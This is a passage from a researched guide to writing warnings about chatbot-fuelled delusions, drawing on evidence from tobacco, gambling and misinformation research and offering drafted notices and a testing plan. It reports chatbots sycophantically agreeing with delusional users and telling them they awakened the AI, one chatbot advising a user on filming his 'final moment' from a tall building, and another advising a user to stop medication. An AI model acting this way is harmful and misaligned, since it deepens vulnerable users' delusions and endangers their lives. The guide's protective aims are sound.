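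These findings apply only partly to chatbots. A pack-a-day smoker may see the pack 7,300 times a year, by Noar's estimate, and everyone understands what quitting means. A chatbot user may not want to quit and may have no reason to. She can also ask the chatbot to comment on the warning. Most importantly, the tobacco trials compare strong warnings with weak ones, so they provide little evidence about whether a single line of text has any effect.

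### Messages during gambling

A chatbot's timed reminder most closely resembles the messages that some gambling sites show during play. New Zealand requires gambling machines in venues to interrupt play with such messages at least every 30 minutes.

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium. The raw numbers from real gambling sites are much less impressive. On one site, players saw a message after 1,000 slot games in a row, and 45 of 4,205 sessions ended when it appeared, compared with 5 of 4,220 at the same point before the site introduced it. This is among the largest effects in the review, above 1 standard deviation, because the number of sessions that ended rose ninefold,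 even though about 99% of players kept playing after the message.

A later version of the message added context, including that "only a few people play more than 1,000 slot games". This raised the share of sessions that ended from 0.7% to 1.4%. Across the review, the largest effects came from messages about the player's own behaviour, such as having reached a spending limit, while general facts about chance sometimes had no effect. But this pattern comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them could explain it. Only two of the studies included a follow-up, after one and two weeks.

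Vague slogans have done worse. Newall (2020) reports three experiments on "when the fun stops, stop", a slogan that British betting companies used for years. In one type of task, people could keep a £3 bonus or gamble with it. The slogan did not reduce gambling in any of the experiments, and the strongest effect in each was a trend towards more gambling.

The player's mood may also affect how well a warning works. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which warnings slowed people down while they were winning but not while they were losing. If the same is true of chatbots, a reminder would help least when a user is already desperate.

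A chatbot company could easily copy the personal messages, since its software can count hours and chat messages as a gambling site counts bets. The harder problem is that users may not see the number as a warning. A gambler who learns that he has lost £400 knows this is bad news, but someone who believes he is about to save the world may be proud of having worked on it for nine hours.

### Social media labels

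Four US states now require health warnings on social media. California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The newest evidence on these warnings comes from an experiment published in September 2026, in which 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 each rated 15 messages on a mock Instagram page. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) reports that warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general scored highest.

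HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens, young adults* (2026) reports that participants expected every warning to discourage them more than a control message, by 0.32 to 0.62 on average. They also rated every health warning except one about addiction higher than a suggestion to take a break from the screen, by 0.16 to 0.30.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone used social media less. The control message was about seatbelts, so any message about social media should be rated as discouraging social media use more than the control did. People also saw all the messages one after another, which tends to exaggerate differences. In Noar's review, ratings differed by 1.37 standard deviations when the same people judged both kinds of cigarette warning, but by 0.51 when separate groups did.

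The comparison with the screen break is more useful because both messages concern social media. It suggests that a reminder that gives a health reason might do better than "Take a break?" alone. But anyone choosing a chatbot warning by asking users which one they like should be careful. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* examined 30 meta-analyses and found that choices such as whether to stress gains or losses usually matter little.

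### Trigger warnings

Trigger warnings tell people that a text, picture or video may upset them, particularly if it touches on a past trauma, so that they can prepare or stay away. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies and found that the warnings help with neither. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, as summarised by Life in Mind (2022), an Australian suicide-prevention project. The numbers of studies come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

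| Outcome | Effect of a warning (d, with 95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) | 5 |
| Distress after seeing it | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 9 |
| Avoiding it | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) | 5 |
| Understanding it | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 3 |

People evidently noticed the warnings, since they became anxious, but the anxiety didn't help them prepare. The Association for Psychological Science points out that these warnings usually describe how a reader may react without explaining how to reduce the reaction.

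Results from daily life are similar. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning looked at the material anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it.

Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students favoured trigger warnings, but their beliefs about the effects fitted the evidence poorly. This is another reason to distrust people's ratings of warnings as evidence that the warnings work. Still, people may reasonably want to know what is coming, even if knowing doesn't reduce their distress.

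Trigger warnings fail to prevent distress, which counts against the idea that knowing about a danger is enough to protect the people most vulnerable to it. But this doesn't show that a chatbot warning would fail, because a trigger warning describes something the reader is about to see and can skip, whereas a delusional spiral builds up over hundreds of messages that each seem harmless.

### Labels on false posts

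Labels on false news have the best record of changing what people believe. Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments in which about 14,000 people judged true and false posts with or without warnings from fact-checkers. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the labels still reduced belief by about 13% and willingness to share by about 17%.

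The content of the label matters. In two large experiments with misleading AI-made images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that warnings made people believe the posts less and want to share them less. Labels that only identified the images as AI-made didn't necessarily change what people did with them. Labels that identify a chatbot as AI seem to have the same weakness.

Explaining a warning also makes people trust it slightly more. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated their trust in a simple flag from experts at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their trust in a note that gave reasons at 0.63.

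The source of a label can also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that labels from every source except other social media users significantly reduced people's intention to share false posts. Labels from an AI worked best, but only among people with little trust in news organisations. Allan Brooks finally believed a second chatbot, Gemini. One case proves little, but a second chatbot may persuade some users more than a health authority would.

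These labels are hard to copy mainly because somebody has to check the claim first. Thousands of people may share the same false headline, so one check protects many readers, but almost every chatbot delusion is private and new. A permanent banner can't show which of the day's 300 replies is wrong. A chatbot, or a separate program monitoring it, could flag a particular claim, but only if it detected the problem.

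### Reporting on suicide

Guidelines for reporting suicide change the story itself instead of warning the reader. They are based on evidence that some coverage leads to more suicides, which researchers call the Werther effect. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting of a death. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of reports about a celebrity's suicide.

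Researchers can't randomly assign countries to read about a suicide, so these studies compare suicides before and after news coverage. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation because suicides rise soon after the coverage and the methods match those reported. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most support a causal link.

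Stories can also protect people. In the Papageno effect, reports about people who came through a crisis are followed by fewer suicides. The effect is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) says only that such stories "may have protective effects", so the evidence for protection is less certain.

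An advisory that mentions a suicide linked to a chatbot should follow these guidelines without changes. Nobody has studied whether stories about AI-associated delusions spread delusions. The worry is reasonable because users of spiral personas already copy one another's prompts, so accounts of people who recovered seem the safer choice.

The #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who post about suicide and self-harm. In The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, the #chatsafe researchers argue that how someone shares distressing material matters more than whether it carries a warning, and that a warning can become a formality. A chatbot company could likewise add a banner instead of improving its chatbot's replies.

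### How a warning takes effect

Noar's team arranged their results as a sequence in which a person notices the warning, reacts to it, changes her beliefs or attitudes, forms an intention and acts. Talking to other people about the warning can help at several points. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

**Noticing** is the easiest to achieve. Pictures attract attention, and Bjørseth and colleagues cite experiments in which gamblers remembered pop-ups better than messages that stayed on the screen, even two weeks later. But people can notice a warning and do nothing about it, as most people who see trigger warnings do.

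Too little research has tested whether people understand warnings. Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025), in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, tested a message that compared safer gambling to riding a rollercoaster. They recommend research on making such metaphors easier to understand. Users would presumably find a warning about "sycophancy" or "recursion" harder to understand than the rollercoaster message.

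The cigarette studies don't support the idea that a warning works only if people **believe the risk applies to them**. In Brewer's trial, picture warnings led more people to try to quit without making them think harm was more likely. The smokers probably knew the risk already, and the pictures brought it to mind, frightened them and started conversations. The belief may matter more for chatbot users, since many have never heard that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion.

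Warnings may fall short most often by not **giving people something to do**. The gambling messages that worked best told people about a limit they had set for themselves, so the next step was obvious. Bokobza's trial, with 4,532 British gamblers, offered direct links to safety tools. Messages that presented these tools as normal for everyone raised the share who intended to protect themselves to 24.5%, from 21.1%. The money was imaginary, and the researchers treat the figure as an upper limit on what people would do in practice.

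Warnings **wear out** over time. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes a study of smokers in four countries. Their reactions to both text and picture warnings partly faded, though Canada's warnings kept their effect better than Britain's. Corrections of false news often lose their effect within days or weeks, according to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026). A chatbot banner that never changes would probably lose its effect faster, because a heavy user might see it all day.

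### How a warning can do harm

Researchers have measured most of the following effects somewhere, but almost never with chatbots.

| Possible harm | Evidence from other fields | Evidence with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a symptom and so noticing it | Measured for the side effects of medicines | None; plausible |
| Reactance, or resistance to being told what to do | Measured for cigarette warnings | None; plausible |
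| Reassurance that everything without a warning is safe | Measured for news headlines | None; plausible |
| Curiosity about the forbidden thing | Measured in some studies of trigger warnings | None; plausible |
| Stigma that stops people seeking help | Measured as stigma, but not clearly as lost help | None; plausible |
| Distrust of accurate information | Measured for news in three countries | One study of students using ChatGPT |

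Doctors call the first of these the nocebo effect. Patients who hear that a pill causes headaches report more headaches, even when the pill has no active ingredient. A list of the early signs of psychosis might likewise lead an anxious user to find them in herself. The trigger-warning studies are mildly reassuring, since the warnings raised anxiety beforehand but did not change later distress. But the studies lasted a single session and did not test whether people started watching themselves for symptoms.

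Reactance to warnings may do little damage. Picture warnings on cigarettes irritated people more than text warnings did, but still increased their intention to quit. *Indonesian Adolescents' Perceptions of Front-of-Package Labels on Packaged Food and Drinks* notes that, in tobacco research, reactance seems to have only a small effect on behaviour and may even accompany more attempts to quit. But smokers rarely think that the health ministry is hiding the truth from them. A user whose chatbot has told him that the authorities want to silence them both could take a stern warning as proof.

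A less obvious risk of warnings is false reassurance. When some headlines are labelled "false", readers may assume that somebody has checked the rest, and believe those more. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* explains this "implied truth effect". Labelling the true headlines as verified removes the effect, but no company could verify every chatbot reply. If a chatbot warned users only when it detected a delusion, they could make the same mistake whenever it missed one.

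The evidence that warnings draw people in by making them curious is mixed. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2023), 80–85% of people wanted or chose to uncover a picture that Instagram had hidden behind a warning. The warning failed to put them off, but perhaps just as many would have looked without it. Some experiments found that a warning made people more likely to choose the material, but the meta-analysis found no overall effect. Telling people what is behind the screen seems harmless, as *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025) found no extra distress from a short description. But a chatbot warning that quoted a prompt for awakening a persona would also tell curious readers how to do it.

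Stigma matters most for the people who most need a warning. According to Bokobza and colleagues, about four in ten of the gamblers most in need of support seek none. In an earlier audit, their organisation found that safer-gambling messages often put all the responsibility on the gambler and none on the company. GambleAware's *Safer gambling video testing technical report* adds that some messages stigmatise people whom gambling has already harmed. The evidence that gentler wording leads these people to seek support is weaker. Bokobza and colleagues' friendlier messages did better than no message, but not significantly better than a plain notice about where to find support.

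Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation had this effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The chatbot version of this harm is the only one in the table with direct evidence. The students who read a short text about ChatGPT then rejected more of its correct answers.

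## Write the warning

Anyone drafting a warning has to decide which harm to prevent, who will read the text, when they will see it, how to word it and what help to offer. These decisions work best in that order because each one limits the next. For example, a warning triggered by software has to suit the many people who will see it by mistake.

### Choose the harm and the action

It helps to first write down what the reader should do, then cut every sentence that doesn't make them more likely to do it. For example, "AI chatbots can be dangerous" gives the reader nothing to do.

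| Harm | Action to ask for |
|---|---|
| A false belief grows during a chat | Explain the idea to someone outside the chat before acting on it |
| Attachment crowds out other people | Arrange to see someone this week |
| The user has almost stopped sleeping | End the chat for the night, and see a doctor if sleep doesn't return |
| The user may hurt himself or someone else | Contact a crisis line or the emergency services now |

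The action a warning recommends should make sense even if the reader's belief is true. For example, someone who really has broken a bank's encryption still needs an expert to confirm it, and someone whose chatbot really has feelings still needs to sleep. This lets the reader follow the advice without first admitting that a chatbot has fooled her.

### Choose the reader

A new user isn't yet attached to a false belief. In Chandra's model, a user who knows about sycophancy from the start discounts every later reply. But a new user also has little reason to care about a warning, and he may read it months before he needs it. The first visit is better suited to asking him to set up safeguards, such as a trusted contact or, as on gambling sites, a limit that later messages can mention.

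With a heavy user, the software can be specific about hours and late nights, as long as it adds advice about what to do.

Users who already believe the story are the hardest to warn, because the chatbot can work almost any text into it. Adele Lopez writes in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a web page from March 2026, that users often recovered after something outside the chat jolted them. A notice for these users should be designed to bring in another person, and a leaflet for the family may help more than any banner.

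Relatives and friends often notice the change but don't know what to do. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man, Michael, who asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project. His friend David found that none of the code ran correctly. Michael believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a critical flaw in physics, and David felt as if he were talking to a cult member. David had no name for the problem and no guidance on how to respond, but a friend can use a request like Michael's as an opening.

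Clinicians mainly need questions to ask. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking patients what they use the chatbot for, how human it seems to them and how much they trust it. They would also ask whether use clusters around sleepless nights, intoxication or acute stress, and would consider reading excerpts from the chats with the patient.

### Choose the moment

A notice before first use reaches every user, and a public advisory also reaches people who never open the app. A notice during a long session arrives closer to the decision it is meant to influence. A notice after a sign of trouble can be the most relevant, but it depends on detecting that sign.

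Chatbots are getting better at detecting some dangers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Delusions also build up over many conversations, so similar notes could help a chatbot decide when to warn users about them. So far, OpenAI uses the notes only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the possible extensions it names are biology and cybersecurity.

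American state officials have asked 13 companies for clear warnings, safety testing and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* adds that companies would also have to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had received harmful sycophantic or delusional output.

Like a product recall, such a notice could name the conversation and explain what was wrong with it, so the user could reconsider what she had already read. In the earlier worked example, a late warning helped only if the user did this. The danger is a false alarm, such as a company mistaking a novelist's draft chapters for delusions and sending her a notice.

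### Count the people a targeted warning would reach

Suppose a company warns only users whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs, and imagine a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

1. 700 people show signs, and the detector flags 630 of them.
2. 999,300 people don't, and the detector flags 9,993 of them.
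3. The company warns 10,623 people, of whom 630, or about 6 in 100, are true cases.

The other 94 might include a horror writer, a student of mysticism and a woman asking how to help her brother through a psychotic episode. With 800 million weekly users, the company would send about 8.5 million warnings a week, and roughly 8 million of them would go to people who show no signs.

The false alarm rate matters far more than the share of cases caught.

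| False alarm rate | False alarms per million users | True cases among 100 people warned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,993 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 39 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 86 |

OpenAI notes that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms, and its own estimate probably includes some false alarms too. If only 0.02% of users showed signs, fewer than 2 of every 100 people flagged by the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would be among them.

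A second check might help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 85 of every 100 people flagged twice would be true cases, but requiring both flags would miss 133 of the 700. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because two detectors will often misclassify the same chapter.

A company could reasonably show a mild notice on weak evidence, but it should have much stronger evidence before it cuts off a chat or contacts a relative. The mild notice must be harmless and useful to the other 94. "Before a big decision, talk to a person you trust" meets both requirements and still gives the other 6 something to do. "You may be losing touch with reality" does not meet them.

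### Decide what to say about consciousness

"This chatbot is not conscious" is short and directly contradicts the persona, but experts dispute the claim, and a user who discovers this may decide that the rest of the warning is wrong too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that today's systems imitate consciousness without having subjective experience (Kahn, 2025, *We should have seen 'seemingly-conscious AI' coming*). Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status (Business Standard, October 2026). AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that nobody can still dismiss the possibility of AI consciousness.

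Researchers who study AI consciousness took a more careful position in a public guide, after a growing number of people emailed them about chatbots that seemed conscious. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, which announced the guide, summarises that position as "probably not conscious, but we cannot be certain". This wording is honest and suits a long guide, but in a banner, a reader already convinced that a chatbot is conscious may notice only the second half.

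For most warnings, it is better to leave open whether chatbots are conscious and correct the harmful claim, which is usually that *this user* woke the chatbot up and must now act. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a 2025 guide on the discussion forum LessWrong, is an example of this approach. In a comment, its author explains that whatever consciousness a chatbot has is probably the same in an "awakening" conversation as in one about geometry homework, and that he didn't mean to call AI systems definitely unconscious.

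Several facts support this without settling the philosophy, and a reader can check them:

- Chatbots have told many people who never met that they awakened the chatbot.
- A chatbot's account of itself can change with the conversation around it.
- A chatbot knows about the user only what she has typed, what the app has saved and what is public.

A warning shouldn't tell the user to settle the matter by asking the chatbot, because neither a claim nor a denial from it proves much. Lopez quotes a user whose ChatGPT persona, when challenged, replied that it had been trying to please. She points out that this reply was probably sycophantic too. A researcher commenting on the forum guide reported early results in which suppressing the internal patterns linked to deception made models claim to have experiences, while strengthening those patterns made them deny it.

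### Neither mock the belief nor join in

Mental health first aid offers the closest existing advice on tone. In *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021) asked professionals, carers and people who had experienced psychosis to rate 515 pieces of advice over three rounds. The 59 who finished were 32 professionals and 27 carers or people who had experienced psychosis. A piece of advice passed if at least 80% of each panel rated it important or essential, and 325 pieces passed. This shows agreement among experienced people, but the study wasn't a trial, so it can't show that the advice improves anyone's health.

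Under two of the approved statements, helpers should use the person's own terms for the experience and prefer everyday words such as "stress" to diagnostic ones. The panels disagreed on whether a helper should "suggest" professional help, which people with lived experience rejected, but both panels accepted "encourage".

The Mental Health Commission of Canada tells helpers not to laugh at delusions, dismiss them or argue about them, and not to inflame paranoia. *Psychosis First Aid Guidelines for Asian Countries* adds that helpers shouldn't try to persuade a person that their belief is wrong.

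Playing along is no better. In an article for NAMI, the US National Alliance on Mental Illness, a contributor recalls a relative advising them not to reveal all the "evidence" of a conspiracy at once. The writer felt relieved that someone else had finally sensed the danger. The article recommends acknowledging the fear and calmly saying you see things differently.

The wording below is invented, and Lumen is the imaginary persona from the first section.

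| Mocks the belief | Joins in | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "Lumen is just autocomplete." | "Lumen would want you to rest." | "Whatever Lumen is, you need sleep." |
| "You have delusions of grandeur." | "Guard your discovery carefully." | "Something this important deserves an expert's check." |
| "Nobody would bother to watch you." | "Be careful whom you trust." | "That sounds frightening. Who could be with you tonight?" |

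A chatbot's own reply is harder to get right, because it has to respond to the particular belief. In a sample that OpenAI published, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, then states that "no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". Saying this in one plain sentence perhaps doesn't count as arguing with him. The reply also suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, but it ends with "Let's keep talking" and a new question, which pulls him back into the chat. Clinicians who rated such replies agreed on whether they were good only 71–77% of the time, so reasonable experts would disagree about how to word this one.

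Notices should also avoid describing the chatbot as living somewhere else. Celeste Campos-Castillo told Higley that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community whose members hope to move to other realities, and some of them see chatbots as a way to get there. Nobody knows whether this contributed to the deaths, but a reminder still should not say anything like "your companion cannot be reached in this world."

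### Describe the pattern without the prompts

Readers need an example they will recognise. Describing what the chatbot says is enough, as in "It may tell you that you woke it up." The warning should leave out the prompt that produced this, since curious readers might try it.

Lopez reports that many personas' manifestos are meant to get into the training data of future chatbots. A popular warning that quotes one at length may also help it get there, so a one-line paraphrase is safer.

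### Suggest a check from outside the chat

The strongest check is review by someone who knows the subject. The forum guide advises users to write the idea in a few sentences, without a chatbot's help, and then show it to other people. Writing it out may reveal that there is less to it than the chat suggested. It also gives an expert something short enough to review, since few people will read thousands of pages of chat.

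A pause has almost no downside. It gives a tired user time to sleep and stops the replies from accumulating, though it can't correct a belief.

A user can open a fresh chat at three in the morning, when friends and experts aren't available. Gemini's assessment led Allan Brooks to stop believing in his discovery. A fresh chat works only if it doesn't include the old history, so the user should switch to another company's chatbot or turn off saved memory, and describe the idea in her own words. She should then ask what evidence would show it to be wrong. According to the forum guide, asking for "brutally honest" criticism doesn't help much, because a chatbot can be told to attack a good idea as easily as to praise a bad one.

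Even then, the second chatbot may agree. In April 2026, *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, from McGill's Office for Science and Society, tested two products with the same series of increasingly delusional messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to continue and asked, "Is there one person—anyone—you can call in the next few minutes?" Gemini 3, in fast mode, directed the writer to a tall building and advised him on filming his "final moment" there.

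A warning that recommends a fresh chat should therefore explain how to interpret the answer. If the chatbot finds a serious flaw, the user should stop and investigate it. If it approves, they have learned very little, since a flattering chatbot would have approved anyway. Nobody should use this check for a decision about medication or when somebody may be in danger.

### Offer help that fits

A crisis line suits someone who is thinking about suicide, but a person who feels wonderful and has slept three hours a night for a week won't see why he should call one. He may agree to see a doctor about his sleep. "Talk to a friend" doesn't help people who have no friends, and UW-Milwaukee's researchers worry about these users, so a warning should offer a way to reach a human being.

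People who have been through a delusional spiral can also help. The Human Line Project runs a support group that had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Brooks, who helped to found it, told Futurism's *Reality Check* that it supports people dealing with the aftermath and tries to get others out of their spirals. Relatives can join too. Members who have been through a spiral can say that the same thing happened to them, which a health authority can't. No trial seems to have tested whether the group speeds recovery, and it can't replace medical care.

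The company also has to make the help reachable, and a working button is more useful for this than another sentence of text. Jared Moore, who led the study of harmed users' chat logs, told Stanford HAI that chatbots have no way to slow a spiralling conversation or route an unstable person towards help.

### Three published warnings

Lopez's *Parasitic AI* gives good advice, but too near the end. It tells people who care about an AI that caring isn't silly, that the AI has no special insight into them, and that they need sleep and friends who will speak up. It also asks everyone else to be kind. But a reader who loves her chatbot has to get past the word "parasitic" and long passages of persona talk before she reaches this advice. The page also presents an example of a seed and one user's result, and it gives no crisis line.

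Two of its suggestions partly go along with the belief. Lopez offers to store a persona in a "sanctuary" for users who feel guilty about leaving. This could free someone who stays out of duty, but it also confirms that there is somebody to abandon. She also writes that an AI that truly cares for the user will want her to sleep and see friends. But this treats the persona as the authority on what the user should do, which backfires if the persona begs her to stay.

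The page works better as an introduction for researchers and worried onlookers. For affected users, I would keep only the closing advice, put it first and add a source of urgent help.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is much more careful with evidence. It gives users concrete signs of over-reliance, such as hiding their use or preferring the chatbot to people. It recommends that patients tell their clinicians which chatbots they use, and that clinicians raise the subject first.

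The advisory tries to warn too many audiences at once, though. It addresses the public, parents, clinicians, developers, researchers and lawmakers in eight recommendations over thirteen pages, so a frightened parent has to search for the relevant advice. It mentions delusions only briefly, and it puts the 988 crisis line in the advice to developers, who are supposed to pass it on. It also asks for persistent reminders that the user is talking to an AI, but the later experiments give little reason to expect these to help much. Listing "mentions of an AI friend" among worrying changes will alarm some parents needlessly. The association could fix most of these faults by publishing a single page for each audience.

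*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* is the best of the three for someone in the early stages. It opens with a list of experiences she may recognise, such as the chatbot choosing a name, often "Nova", or calling her the first person to understand it. It promises not to be demeaning, explains how a chatbot picks up on what the user wants, and gives her a task she can do today.

The guide gets the tone wrong twice. It says the awakening "isn't real" before giving any reasons, and it compares believers to people who think they are in a relationship with Severus Snape, a Harry Potter character. It also ends with advice on getting posts accepted by the forum. It quotes a user who ended up in a mental health facility, but it doesn't offer advice on lost sleep or list a crisis line.

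### Draft 1: an in-chat notice

This draft and the two after it are untested. They use American phone numbers, which a publisher elsewhere would have to replace.

> You've been chatting for two hours. This chatbot sometimes agrees with people who are wrong. Before a big decision that can wait, sleep on it and talk to a person you trust.
>
> [Button: Find someone to talk to]

The notice has 37 words, including the button. Every user would see it after two hours, so it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with a particular user, and a company could show the same text when a detector raises a weak alarm.

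| Choice | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|
| Two hours | A guess. China's draft rules used this interval, but no published trial seems to have compared intervals |
| The user's own time | Gambling messages about a player's own behaviour did better than general facts |
| "Sometimes agrees" | Tests of many chatbots support it. It is more definite than "may agree", which might help |
| Nothing about being an AI | Nearly everyone in the experiments already knew |
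| "That can wait" | Without these words, the notice could delay someone whom the chatbot has rightly told to go to hospital |
| "Sleep on it" | Only single cases link lost sleep to these episodes, but the advice is cheap |
| "A person you trust" | Some users trust their chatbot more than anyone, so "someone" is too vague |
| The button | Isolated users may have nobody to ask. It should lead to human services, including a crisis line |

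The second sentence resembles the warnings that failed to change people's judgement in Ibrahim's experiment. The draft also gives users something to do, which those warnings did not. That makes it worth testing, but it may not work either.

### Draft 2: a page for families

> **Worried about someone and their chatbot?**
>
> Some people who chat with an AI for hours a day come to believe that they have awakened it, or that they have made a great discovery with its help. The chatbot may agree. Long chats and unusual ideas are not an illness in themselves.
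>
> **Take it seriously if several of these are new**
>
> - They hardly sleep, or have given up work or friends for the chatbot.
> - They feel chosen, watched or in danger.
> - They are spending money, leaving a job or stopping medication because of the chats.
>
> **Talk to them**
>
> Pick a calm moment and start with what you have seen: "You've hardly slept this week, and I'm worried." Ask about the chats, and listen. Don't laugh, argue about the belief or pretend to share it. You can say, "That sounds frightening. I see it differently, and I want to help."
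>
> If they think they have made a discovery, offer to help them show it to an expert. Don't delete the chatbot or read their chats in secret. Keep inviting them to things, even if they say no.
>
> **Get help**
>
> Don't wait for it to pass. Encourage them to see a doctor, and offer to go along. Tell the doctor what you have noticed, and mention the chatbot.
>
> Call 911 if they may hurt themselves or someone else, or if they have strange beliefs and have recently had a baby. If you aren't sure, call or text 988. Relatives can use it too. Lock away guns and medicines if you can safely.
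>
> The Human Line Project runs a support group for people who have been through this and their families.

| Choice | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|
| "Several of these" | Cottrill and colleagues' panels agreed that a group of signs means more than a single one |
| No mention of spirals or consciousness | The imagery may change, and many healthy people believe that AI is conscious |
| No "psychosis" or "delusion" | The panels preferred everyday words, and the person may well find the leaflet |
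| Neither argue nor pretend | The first-aid guidelines and the NAMI article |
| Offering an expert | Brooks and a few others changed their minds after an outside opinion. A relative's help is untested |
| Not deleting the chatbot | Users have grieved when companies removed personas. Nobody has studied removal by relatives |
| "Don't wait for it to pass" | Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) warns against assuming that signs will go away or are just a phase |
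| Urgent help after a birth | The panels wanted an immediate call to a crisis team, because psychosis after childbirth can worsen rapidly |

An unsigned web page, *For Family & Friends*, gives similar advice, and the lines on private chats, invitations and locking away guns and medicines are based on it. It also lists crisis numbers for several countries. However, it classes the belief that an AI is conscious as a delusion, and by that standard perhaps a tenth of American adults would be delusional. It also recommends its own tool for analysing conversations, and families have no way to judge the tool's accuracy.

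### Draft 3: a public advisory

> **When a chatbot agrees too much.** AI chatbots sometimes agree with people who are wrong. Some people, including some who had never had psychosis before, have had delusions that grew worse while a chatbot agreed with them. Chatbots have told many people that they had awakened an AI or made a historic discovery, but what a chatbot tells you is not proof. If this happens to you, stop the chat and get some sleep. Then explain what it told you, in your own words, to a friend or an independent expert. Ask a doctor before you change any medication. Take extra care if you have ever had psychosis or mania. If you have almost stopped sleeping, see a doctor soon and mention the chatbot. If you are worried about someone else, ask how they are sleeping, and listen before you disagree. **If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988. If anyone is in immediate danger,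 call 911.**

The advisory is 150 words long, including its title. Unlike the family page, it uses the words "delusions" and "psychosis", because people who have had these diagnoses need to know that the advice is for them. Other readers may then decide that it isn't for them, so the title and first sentence describe something that could happen to anyone.

| Choice | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|
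| "While a chatbot agreed" | Logs and hospital records document worsening, but they don't prove that the chatbot caused it |
| No figures | OpenAI's percentage would need a date and an explanation of false alarms |
| "Awakened an AI" and "a historic discovery" | Both are common in the logs, and a warning about mysticism alone would miss people like Brooks |
| "A chatbot's word is not proof" | True whether or not any AI is conscious |
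| "In your own words" | A pasted chat brings its praise and its assumptions along |
| The line on medication | Eugene Torres stopped his medication on a chatbot's advice |
| No story of a death | Reporting guidelines on suicide advise great care, and 150 words leave no room for it |

All three drafts leave out the suggestion to start a fresh chat. Doing this safely takes more instructions than a short notice can hold, and a reader who remembers only "ask another chatbot" might choose one that agrees with her.

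## Test the warning and collect the missing evidence

Nobody knows yet whether the three drafts would help anyone. Testing in stages limits the harm if they don't, because a test with 30 people can reveal a bad sentence before millions read it. The table sets out a plan for testing the in-chat notice. The thresholds are suggestions, since this field has no agreed standards.

| Stage | Main outcomes | Comparison | Harms to watch for | When to stop |
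|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with about 30 people | Readers can say what the notice asks them to do | A second wording | Shame, distress, return of an old belief | Rewrite if even one reader takes the notice as advice to delay urgent help |
| Randomised test over four weeks | Confidence in false claims; talking to someone before a big decision | No notice, and a plain suggestion to take a break | Distrust of correct answers, loneliness, fear of being ill | Drop the notice if confidence in true claims falls as much as in false ones; halt at once if reviewers link a serious injury to it |
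| Staged release, starting with 1% of users | Signs of psychosis or mania; use overnight; people who reach human help | Randomly chosen users without the notice | Users hide their beliefs, change chatbots or stop asking about their health | Pause if signs of illness are more common with the notice and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in ten |
| Monitoring | The same measures every month, and reports of harm | A small group still without the notice | The notice wears out, or a new model explains it away | Withdraw it after a year unless a new comparison still shows a benefit |

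### Ask readers to explain the notice
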